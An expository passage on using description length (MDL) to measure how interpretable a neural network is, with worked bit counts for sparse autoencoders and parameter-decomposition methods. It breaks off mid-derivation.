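# Description length as a measure of how interpretable a neural network is

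## Explanations as messages: the basic idea and its terms

A neural network is a program made almost entirely of numbers. Training sets a large group of these numbers, called the weights or parameters. The network processes an input layer by layer, using the weights to multiply and add. Each layer produces more numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the output. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight and activation, but a reader can learn almost nothing from these numbers alone about how the network does its task. Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes, and how, in a way that a person can follow.

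There is no settled way to grade such statements, and several research groups have looked for one in information theory. They propose that a good explanation is short and still lets someone rebuild what the network does. They measure its length in bits. The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to send it to a receiver, using a code that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. An explanation here can be a sentence, a program, a learned dictionary or a way of dividing the network into parts, as long as the receiver can use it to approximately rebuild the network's behaviour or its internal states.

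### A rule with three exceptions

Suppose a network controls an alarm. Its input is the position of ten switches, each on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Its output either sounds the alarm or keeps it silent. The sender knows the output for every input, while the receiver knows only that there are ten switches and one alarm.

The sender can always transmit the full table as 1,024 bits, one per input in an agreed order. This requires no insight into the network and works equally well for any network with ten switches.

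Now suppose the sender notices that the alarm nearly always sounds when switch 3 is on and switch 7 is off, and otherwise stays silent. The sender and receiver share a language for such rules, which marks each of the ten switches as "must be on", "must be off" or "does not matter". The language contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Picking out one of M items takes log₂ M bits, so naming the rule takes 15.85 bits, or 16 after rounding up. A receiver who gets only the rule will predict 1,021 outputs correctly and three wrongly.

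Those three can go in a list. Naming one input out of 1,024 costs 10 bits, and the receiver then simply flips the rule's prediction for that input. The receiver must also know how long the list is. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives a simple code that spends 2 log₂ k + 1 bits on a positive whole number k. To leave room for an empty list, the sender transmits the number of exceptions plus one, which is 4 and costs 5 bits. The whole message comes to

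16 (rule) + 5 (length of list) + 30 (three exceptions) = 51 bits,

and it reproduces the table perfectly at a twentieth of the cost. (A cleverer code would save another 2.6 bits, because the order of the exceptions carries no information.)

A message built this way, with a hypothesis first and then the corrections that recover the data from it, is a two-part code. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, tells a statistician to prefer the hypothesis H that gives the data D the shortest total message:

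L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) the length of the data once the receiver has the hypothesis. A longer rule that also covered the three exceptions would be worth sending if it added fewer than 34 bits (the sender would still spend 1 bit to announce an empty list). In the other direction, exceptions can swamp a rule. With 99 of them the message would run to about 1,020 bits, and with 100 to about 1,030, at which point the bare table is cheaper even though the rule still holds for nine inputs in ten.

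That last result is partly due to the code, because listing exceptions one by one is inefficient when there are many. The standard remedy is to let the hypothesis assign probabilities, and to use −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P. If both sides assume the rule holds with probability 0.9 on each input, a correct prediction takes 0.15 bits and a wrong one 3.32 bits. With a hundred exceptions, the corrections then take about 473 bits, compared with 1,014 for the list. Papers in this field move freely between bits and loss because −log₂ P, summed over the data, is the cross-entropy loss that people minimise when they train a classifier.

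The two sides must agree on a code before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise they could easily design one that gives the alarm's table the one-symbol name "1". When the code is fixed in advance, there are few short messages to go around, and Grünwald shows by counting them that at most one in 2ᵏ of all binary sequences of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. The alarm's table shrinks by 973 bits, so the chance that coin tosses would produce a table this compressible is below one in 2⁹⁷⁰. A short description is therefore strong evidence of regularity, although the exact number of bits depends on the language the two sides chose.

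The most general choice is a full programming language. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. This is low for 0001 repeated 2,500 times, because a single loop prints the sequence. For 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence itself. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the sequence, so the choice of language matters little for very long sequences but can matter a lot for short ones. A worse problem is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence. Practical MDL therefore uses weaker languages, like the one for switches, in which the shortest description can be computed.

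### The same sum applied to a network

Statisticians use MDL to choose a model of some data. To turn it into a measure of interpretability, one puts the trained network in the place of the data and the explanation in the place of the hypothesis. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write this out in general form. Stripped of their notation, it reads

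L(network's behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(network's behaviour | explanation).

They call the first term on the right complexity and the second faithfulness, though the second term measures unfaithfulness, because it is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the network.

A network differs from ordinary data in one respect that matters here. Measurements are noisy, and a statistician needs the sum to decide how much of the wobble to model. A network has no noise of that kind, since anyone can run it on any input and see exactly what comes out. Gauderis and colleagues therefore pull the two terms apart and look for the least complex explanation whose error stays under a threshold:

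minimise L(explanation), subject to error(network, explanation) ≤ ε.

Problems take this form in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how few bits are enough when a given amount of error is acceptable. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) likewise defines minimal description length as the length of the shortest description with a loss below ε.

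For the alarm network, the message takes all 51 bits if no errors are allowed, and 16 bits, for the rule alone, if three are. If errors are allowed on a third of the inputs, no message is needed, because a receiver who assumes that the alarm never sounds will be wrong only about a quarter of the time. The plain sum doesn't let one choose a tolerance. It always counts one bit of explanation the same as one bit of correction, and the corrections, unlike the explanation, grow with the number of inputs on which one checks the network.

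A short, accurate description is not necessarily an explanation. A zip file of the alarm's table might be small, but nobody would learn anything from it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the example of a zip file to argue that an explanation is a compression that helps someone understand. They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

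In the alarm example, one network might compute its output by adding a number when switch 3 is on and subtracting a number when switch 7 is on. Another might store each of the 256 alarm-sounding patterns separately. The 16-bit rule predicts the outputs of both equally well, but it describes the inner workings of only the first. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set the stricter condition that the receiver must be able to rebuild what each component does, to within ε, from the explanation of that component.

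### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

"The description length of a neural network" can mean at least four things, and most of the older literature uses the phrase for something other than the length of an explanation. Suppose the alarm network has 16 hidden units between the switches and the output, which gives it 193 weights. Its makers trained it on 500 labelled examples, and it now gives each correct label a probability of 0.99.

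| What the sender transmits | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The 500 training labels, to a receiver who already has the network | about 7 |
| The weights, at 32 bits each | 6,176 |
| The 16 hidden activations for all 1,024 inputs, at 8 bits each | 131,072 |
| An explanation of the network's behaviour: the rule and its exceptions | 51 |

The tradition began with descriptions of data. *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978) proposed choosing a model for a time series by minimising the number of digits needed to write the series down. This criterion determines both the number of parameters and their values.

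In 1993, Hinton and van Camp applied description length to a network's weights in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender who sees inputs and correct outputs and a receiver who sees only the inputs. The sender fits a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the difference between the network's output and the correct one for each training case. Weights that tolerate a lot of random noise take fewer bits to send because they can be specified less precisely. The method was meant to improve performance on new data when training examples are few, not to help people read the weights.

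The obvious version of this scheme looks hopeless for large networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Sending the labels with no model takes 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000 bits. Sending a good network's weights as 32-bit numbers takes more than 8.6 million bits, not counting the labels.

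They get around this problem with prequential coding. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model, and both sides train identical networks on them. The sender uses that network to encode the next block of labels, both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats until every label has been sent. For MNIST, the total was 4,100 bits, about 2% of the number needed without a model. The sender never transmits the weights, but the receiver ends up with both the labels and the trained network, so the 4,100 bits must cover both.

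Researchers are still working out how much of such a total belongs to the network. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the final network, and treating the remainder as the information in the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction as a heuristic for the length of a trained model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have since proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. On two standard image datasets, the remainder also had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

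Other research has studied activations rather than weights. Hinton and Zemel (1996), in *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network*, derived an MDL objective for autoencoders, networks that turn an input into a set of internal numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Later researchers studied how much information a network's internal representations keep about its inputs. Yang and colleagues complain that researchers use the word "compression" for both activations and weights but have studied the two separately, so it is unclear whether they are measuring the same property.

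Only the length of an explanation is proposed as a measure of interpretability. The other three indicate how well a network fits its data, how much storage it needs, or how well it will do on new data. For example, a figure of 4,100 bits for MNIST is good evidence that the network has found real structure in the digits, but it doesn't show how the network recognises a seven.

### Sparse autoencoders and L0

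Sending activations and explaining them overlap more than the table suggests, because the most widely used tool in the field, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), produces explanations of activations. An SAE is a second, smaller program trained on the activations of the network under study. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name.

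In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers,

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then multiplies each number in the list by its own dictionary direction and adds up the results to get an approximation of x. Training balances two aims, a close reconstruction and a list that consists mostly of zeros. The number of entries that are *not* zero, averaged over inputs, is called L0. It is the usual measure of sparsity, and low values are better.

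Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a typical case involving one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The layer produces 768 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). A public SAE for that layer has a dictionary of 25,000 features and an L0 of 65, and its reconstructions account for 93% of the variance in the activations. A researcher can therefore examine about 65 features per token instead of 768 numbers with no evident meaning, but the features miss the other 7% of the variance.

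Both settings depend on how the SAE is designed, so neither is a discovery about GPT-2. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that whoever trains the SAE chooses the width of the dictionary, which is distinct from the unknown number of features in the network itself. The designer also influences L0. Some designs fix the number of active features for every input, and others fix only the average, so that a complicated input can use more of them than a simple one. Whatever the settings, if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

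An SAE can be treated as a message in which the sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each input, the active features and their strengths. The reconstruction error still has to be corrected. L0 measures only part of the description length, because it counts the active features but leaves out the information needed to identify them.

### What to describe, to whom, and how closely

Activations are only one of the things an explanation could describe. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that most interpretability methods already look for short descriptions, but of different things. Their method gives short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, whereas SAEs give short descriptions of the activations. They would ultimately like a short description of the computation itself, the whole series of steps from input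 to output, and they concede that a short list of parameters is only a proxy for that. In other groups' proposals, the sender transmits a proof about the network's accuracy or a text for a human reader.

Gauderis and colleagues hold that the quality of an explanation depends on the goals and abilities of its receiver, and a message that is short for a computer may be long for a human. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a single decomposition of a network to serve at many levels of tolerance, from a rough sketch with only the most important parts to a full account that recovers all of the network's performance.

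*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar list through statistics, without focusing on description length. Under its definition, an interpretability task must specify which questions about the network the explanation must answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure error. Proposals to measure interpretability by description length make these choices differently, so two of them can assign very different numbers to the same network even when both are calculated correctly. They differ on what the message should describe, who should receive it, and how much error the receiver should accept.

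## The view that an explanation is a short code for activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues gave the first full account of an explanation as a message about activations. They imagine a sender who wants to pass one layer's activations to a friend, within some tolerance ε. The tolerance can apply to the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones, or to the harm done to the network's predictions when the rebuilt ones replace the originals. The sender transmits an SAE's list of feature strengths, z, and the friend rebuilds the activations with the SAE's decoder. The list and the decoder together make up the explanation, so

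DL = |z| + |decoder|,

where DL is the description length and both terms are in bits.

The paper compares z to a program's source code and the decoder to a compiler, which the friend needs only once no matter how many programs arrive. It therefore drops the second term when the dataset is large. For example, the decoder of the public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features holds 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. That adds 154 bits per token if the sender transmits activations for a million tokens, but only 0.15 bits per token for a billion.

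Naming an active feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes B bits, where B depends on how coarsely one can round. With L0 features active on an average token,

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D).

This is a rough upper bound, because a sender who knows how often each feature takes each value can use shorter codewords for the common values, especially zero. The average number of bits needed for feature i then falls to its entropy, H(pᵢ) = −Σ pᵢ(z) log₂ pᵢ(z), and the description length is the sum of these entropies over all features.

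The paper recommends that SAEs be "sparse, but not too sparse", and the bound shows why. To keep the same accuracy with fewer active features, an SAE usually needs a larger dictionary, which makes every index longer. With L0 = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, doubling the dictionary shortens the message only if it brings L0 down to 62 or less. Someone judging by L0 alone would accept any reduction, however large the dictionary.

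### The GPT-2 figures, recalculated

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the GPT-2 SAE with two extremes. In the dense one, the sender transmits all 768 activations. In the sparse one, the dictionary has a separate entry for every set of activations that could occur, so exactly one feature is active per token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences are 128 tokens long, so this dictionary has D = 50,257¹²⁸ entries.

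| What the sender transmits for each token | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| All 768 activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry from the all-inclusive dictionary | 7 + 128 × 15.6 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 for the last row, which is the product of the 7 bits for the strength and the 1,999 bits for the index. Its formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits.

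After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the two extremes swap ranks, and the SAE's lead over the sparse extreme shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.4. That lead depends on an index that is longer than necessary. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at the tenth token depend only on the first ten tokens, and 156 bits are enough to identify them. Averaged over the 128 positions, the index takes about 1,007 bits. The all-inclusive dictionary then beats the SAE, and it reproduces the activations exactly. It loses only if the description length includes the dictionary itself, which has about 10⁶⁰² entries. No dataset is large enough to make the dictionary's length negligible, so the argument for leaving out the decoder fails in the case that the authors wanted to rule out.

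The comparison with dense activations has a different weakness, acknowledged in the paper, which is that the SAE loses 7% of the variance while the dense code loses none. As a rough correction, rate-distortion theory implies that an ideal code with the same 7% loss needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per activation. That is 1,473 bits for 768 activations, only slightly more than the SAE's 1,405. Coding each feature by its entropy would also reduce the SAE's figure to at most 1,107 bits, with 652 to identify the 65 active features out of 25,000 and 455 for their strengths. Both totals are upper limits, so they don't show which code is shorter at equal accuracy, but most of the apparent fourfold saving came from letting the SAE make errors.

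### Why the decoder needs restrictions

A more basic difficulty is that a network's activations are a function of its input. If the receiver has a copy of GPT-2, the sender can transmit the text, and the receiver can run the network on it to get the exact activations at every layer. Each token takes at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, about a ninetieth of what the SAE needs. Ordinary text takes fewer bits per token, because the sender and receiver can use the network's predictions to code the next token. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the length of such a code is approximately the network's cross-entropy on the text.

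The receiver also needs the network, but the network has a fixed size, like the SAE's decoder, so sending it adds few bits per token when the dataset is large. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which at 32 bits each come to about 4 billion bits, or 4 bits per token over a billion tokens. With the network included, the whole message still takes fewer than 20 bits per token.

A search for the shortest code over all possible decoders returns the network itself as the decoder, with its input text as the code. This is not an explanation, because the receiver ends up with an unexplained network and some text, which the researcher had at the start. Description length therefore measures interpretability here only if the sender and receiver agree in advance on what kind of decoder the receiver may use.

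Engineers have built codes that show the problem in a milder form. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) concerns networks whose layers are split across machines that send each other activations. A learned code reduced GPT-2's activations from 12,288 bits per token to 150 without making the network's text predictions worse. That is about a ninth of the SAE's figure, so a measure based on length alone would rank this code as more interpretable than SAE features, even though its purpose is to save bandwidth.

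Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the decoder by a condition they call independent additivity. An explanation e of a set of active features is independently additive if

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …,

so that someone who understands each feature alone also understands them together. Their reason is the limited working memory of human readers. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains 312 million pairs, and nobody can study them all to learn how each feature changes the meaning of the others. The condition also matters for experiments, because a researcher who strengthens one feature can predict the effect without first checking the rest. A linear decoder, like that of an ordinary SAE, meets it. So do some decoders that arrange features in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is. Decoders with arbitrary nonlinear interactions do not, and that excludes GPT-2 itself.

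The additivity condition still allows some codes that are hard to interpret. The all-inclusive dictionary meets it because only one feature is active per token, so there is nothing to add up. Dense activations also meet it, and the paper counts them as independently additive in the GPT-2 comparison, though it earlier called them too entangled to interpret. A decoder can add up separate terms even if those terms mean nothing to a reader. Counting the dictionary's length as part of the description length would rule out the all-inclusive dictionary but not dense activations.

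Even an SAE of modest size can have a short, accurate code made of features that a reader would not want. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a toy model in which every input is a sum of known concepts, each present or absent. If two concepts usually occur together, a single feature for both can reconstruct most of the inputs that contain either, using one active feature instead of two. When the limit on active features is tight, the most accurate SAE therefore mixes concepts. They prove that whenever it does, an SAE with one concept per feature can match its accuracy only by using more active features. They make strong assumptions, such as that the concepts point in mutually perpendicular directions, and they measure code length by L0 instead of bits. But the basic reason for the result does not depend on those choices,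 because a code gets shorter by exploiting regularities in the data, including which concepts often occur together.

### Strokes and bounces

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn their definition into a procedure for choosing among SAEs:

1. Set the tolerance ε.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different dictionary sizes and different L0, that all stay within it.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance, which gives the precision the message needs.
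4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths and add them up.
5. Keep the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their SAEs encoded the images themselves, so there was no network to explain. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 and found that about 5 bits per active feature were enough, because rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

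Small dictionaries with a high L0 gave long messages because the strengths took up most of the bits. Their features were small fragments of digits or patterns spread over the image. Large dictionaries with a low L0 also gave long messages, because of the indices, and their features looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest message came from a dictionary with an intermediate size and L0, whose features looked like pen strokes, long enough to recognise but common to several digits.

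This is the result one would want, whereas choosing the lowest L0 would have selected the memorised digits. However, it relies on the authors' own inspection of a sample of features. Strokes are also a natural vocabulary for handwriting, and nobody can say in advance what the natural vocabulary is for the inside of a language model. The authors also noticed that the description length began to rise at about the dictionary size where more features stopped being active on any input, but they did not test this systematically.

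"Features as The Simplest Factorization", a short note in the AI company Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, had already proposed looking for such a minimum. It addresses how many features a dictionary should have. A dictionary with too few misses some features, and one with too many splits true features into pieces. The note proposes to define features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. Its method writes the activations as a product A = SD, where S holds the feature strengths for every input and D is the dictionary. It then sorts the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, uses the histogram as a probability distribution P, and adds up −log₂ P over all the entries. This sum, called the "total information" of the factorisation, includes the entries of the dictionary and so penalises an oversized one.

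The researchers tested the measure on synthetic data whose true factors they knew. They generated sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions, and ran dictionary learning with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the curve "bounced", improving until the dictionary had as many entries as there were true factors and then turning back. The solutions at the turning point also matched the true factors best.

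Anthropic asked readers to treat this like preliminary work that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting, and wrote that bounces in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard the minimum they found on MNIST as a similar bounce in non-synthetic data. It suggests that the method works on natural images, but it isn't evidence about whether a language model has a true number of features.

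### Codes for the activations of real networks

The five-step procedure can only choose among SAEs that are already trained, and training many of them takes a lot of compute. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested putting the entropy into the training objective instead. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) do something close to this in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Their autoencoder rounds each number in its code to 0 or 1, which makes entropy easy to compute. During training they penalise the entropy of the code over batches of 512 activation vectors. They also penalise correlations between features, so that the features' separate entropies add up to roughly the entropy of the whole code.

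They first tested the method on artificial data generated from exactly r coin flips. The measured entropy was about r bits with the entropy penalty and clearly too high without it. The formula they print includes only the term for features that are on, so a feature that is on half the time counts for half a bit instead of one, and their absolute figures need some caution for that reason. On Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the entropy of a layer's activations grew with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, later in deeper layers. In a sentiment-classification task, however, worked examples in the prompt lowered the entropy at the position where the model gives its answer.

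Cho and colleagues also report that their method found more interpretable features than the SAEs they compared it with. This is the most direct evidence so far that a penalty on code length helps with language models, but a language model scored the features, using a procedure the researchers had designed.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, also restrict features to on and off, but they do so because researchers had worried that the exact strengths of SAE features contain hidden, uninterpretable information. A feature that can only be on or off has no strength to send, so B in the formula drops to zero. For the GPT-2 SAE, that would cut the message from 1,405 bits to 950.

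They trained binary and ordinary versions on SmolLM2, a family of small language models, mostly using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They scored each feature by having a language model write an explanation of it, then having a language model use the explanation to guess where the feature would be active. The binary features scored higher on average, but the binary versions damaged SmolLM2's predictions more. When features were weighted by how often they were active, the ordinary versions scored slightly higher.

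The cause was a group of binary features that were active extremely often and that the scorer could not make sense of. In one layer, the most frequent was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once carried by weak activations had moved into these features. This fits the entropy formula well, since a feature active on half of all tokens takes a full bit per token to encode, the most that an on-off feature can take. Some of the bits saved on strengths are therefore used for indices instead. The simple bound L0 × (B + log₂ D) does not capture this, because it assigns the same number of bits to every active feature.

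Mencattini and colleagues studied how existing interpretability scores relate to short codes, using SAEs trained on Google's Gemma. They compared pairs in which one SAE did at least as well as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one. Based on their theory, they expected the better SAE to have more mixed features as a trade-off. Scores in which a language model judges the features showed the opposite in 89% of the pairs for one SAE design, and they conclude that these scores are unreliable.

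That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem concerns the best SAE possible within given limits, and one trained SAE can still beat another on every measure. At face value, the 89% is evidence that short and accurate codes are easier to interpret, but only mild evidence, because L0 is not the length of the code. A larger dictionary can reduce both L0 and the error, and neither includes the extra length of its indices.

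Some recent methods do include the dictionary in the description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets its training objective as the sum of the code lengths for the remaining error, the feature strengths, and the dictionary entries that are used at all.

The most complete accounting concerns a vision model. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, compare SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are blocks, small groups of directions that become active together. They give an example from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. An SAE splits the orientation of a curve into many narrow features, while a single block covers the full circle and uses its internal coordinates to give the angle. For a dictionary of G blocks with k active at a time, they count

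L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary) / N,

where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of G, the residual is the part of the activations that the blocks leave unexplained, and N is the number of tokens (here, image patches) that share the dictionary. This brings back both of the costs that the GPT-2 comparison left out.

Blocks save bits mainly in the first term. Suppose a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions each, and 16 blocks are active. Specifying which ones are active takes 164 bits. An SAE with the same directions and the same number of active coordinates needs 497 bits to specify 48 active features out of 24,576. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but they require more coordinates, so the total number of bits reaches a minimum at some block size.

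Fel and colleagues compared all codes at the same level of error. To choose that level, they degraded the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model, and found that image classification and segmentation hardly got worse until 20% of the variance was gone. They then trained 288 dictionaries. In the version where the directions within a block are perpendicular, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions and beat one-dimensional blocks, the equivalent of an SAE, at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three.

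In a version with fewer constraints, the best block size was between one and three, so in some settings an ordinary SAE did as well as anything else. The minima were shallow, and the authors trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. Their result is more modest than the bounce Anthropic hoped for. Description length favoured one shape of feature over another at equal accuracy, in one layer of one model, but it did not determine how many features the model has.

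## The view that an explanation is a short list of the parameters in use

The shortest code for a network's activations describes the results of its computation but doesn't explain the network itself, so some researchers decompose the weights, which carry out the computation. Goodfire, the AI company behind the most developed method of this kind, argues that reading activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

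*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a related complaint. A dictionary learned from activations captures whatever patterns they contain, including patterns that no later layer uses, so its features may be features of the activations and not of the model. One author agreed in the comments that this argument is not conclusive. It is still a reason to study weights, because a pattern that no weight responds to has no effect on what the network does.

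### Mechanistic description length

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. They work with this vector because training gradually stores everything the network learns in it. In their example, a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps across many neurons in several layers. A single component should hold that fact, and deleting that component should change the output on inputs that need the fact and no others.

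They derive their objective, mechanistic description length, from the cost of telling a receiver which components the network uses on an input x:

L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank), summed over the components in use on x.

C is the number of components, so identifying one takes log₂ C bits. A component's rank is its number of elementary operations, summed over all weight matrices. Each operation measures how strongly the input points in one direction and outputs that amount along another. α is the description length added for each operation.

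The formula closely resembles the bound for SAEs, L0 × (B + log₂ D), except that a large component adds more to the description length than a small one. The value of α also determines how finely the network is divided. When α = 0, the shortest description is a single component that contains the whole network. When α is very large, no component contains more than one operation.

Nobody can minimise this sum directly, because there are too many combinations of components to test. The paper's practical method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to an output. It keeps the k largest contributors and trains them to reproduce the output on their own. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three small artificial networks with a small error. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to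 guess k in advance, and the gradient estimates are often inaccurate.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) dealt with all three problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their method, SPD, works with single operations inside single matrices, trains a function to predict which of them matter on each input, and checks the predictions by removing the others at random. They tested it only on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

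### How VPD divides a network

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent performs one elementary operation, reading the direction v_c and writing the direction u_c. One of the larger matrices in the language model holds 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million, while a subcomponent of that matrix needs only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets VPD separate mechanisms that share the same directions. The remainder Δ holds whatever the subcomponents miss.

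The parts of a good decomposition should have four properties:

- They are parameter-faithful, meaning that they add up to the network's weights. The remainder guarantees this, and a penalty keeps the remainder small.
- They are minimal, so that as few as possible matter on any one input.
- They are mechanistically faithful. The parts that matter on an input reproduce the output, whichever of the other parts are also present.
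- They are simple, in that each contains as little computational machinery as possible.

VPD trains a second network alongside the subcomponents to determine which of them matter. This network takes all the activations as input and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Removing a subcomponent with g = 0 should not affect the output, while one with g = 1 should not be removable at all. A penalty on the sum of these importances keeps the list of subcomponents in use short.

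The next step is to test the importances by removing things. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g = 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent may vanish, stay, or shrink to some fraction of its size. The masked network should give the same output as the original for every possible choice of the r's. Training penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs, which measures how badly the masked network's predictions stand in for the original's.

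Nobody can try every choice, so VPD samples in two ways. It keeps SPD's random draws to cover the typical case and adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the values of r that do the most damage. Random draws alone were too weak a test. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversary, they found masks that made the output worse than random guessing, even though the masks touched nothing that the method had marked as fully important.

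Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the 28 million that VPD decomposed, which exclude the model's vocabulary tables. The receiver of an explanation doesn't need the importance network, because the sender transmits its outputs. But a person who wants to know which subcomponents a new input will use has to run this network, which is as hard to interpret as any other.

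### The lookup table that passes the easy tests

The network's output must stay the same when unimportant components are removed in any combination, because otherwise a decomposition can be perfect on every training input and explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a decomposition. Each training input x gets an invented component θ_x that gives the right output when it is the only one in the network. This component has importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component, with importance 0 everywhere, is chosen so that all the components add up to the network's weights.

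A decomposition with one component for each training input can be parameter-faithful, meaning that its components sum to the network's parameters. Only one component matters on each input, and with a million training inputs, naming that component takes 20 bits. But someone could build this decomposition without looking inside the network, and it wouldn't help with a new input. It is the counterpart of a dictionary that includes every activation.

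A network with a single weight shows how the masks exclude it. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. Each made-up component is then a weight of 2, and the last component has to be −4:

2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2.

On input 1, the first component alone gives the correct output, 2, and so do all four together. A researcher who compares only these two cases will see no error. But if the second component is kept along with the first, the weight becomes 4 and so does the output. VPD requires every such mixture to give 2, which is possible only if the unimportant components are all zero. The only economical decomposition left is the true one, a single weight of 2 that matters on every input.

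In a real network, the same requirement makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of larger parts of the data. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both, which a code for activations does not guarantee.

### Charging for frequent use

Limiting each subcomponent to one operation does not guarantee that it is simple enough, because two unrelated circuits can sometimes share a rank-one matrix. This can happen, for example, when one circuit operates on positive values of the input direction and the other on negative values. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. The penalty on importances does not help separate the circuits. If each matters on 500 different tokens, the total is 1,000 whether they share a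 subcomponent or have one each.

They therefore add a penalty that rises slightly faster than the frequency of use, and they motivate it by the precision with which one has to write down a subcomponent. The derivation has three steps:

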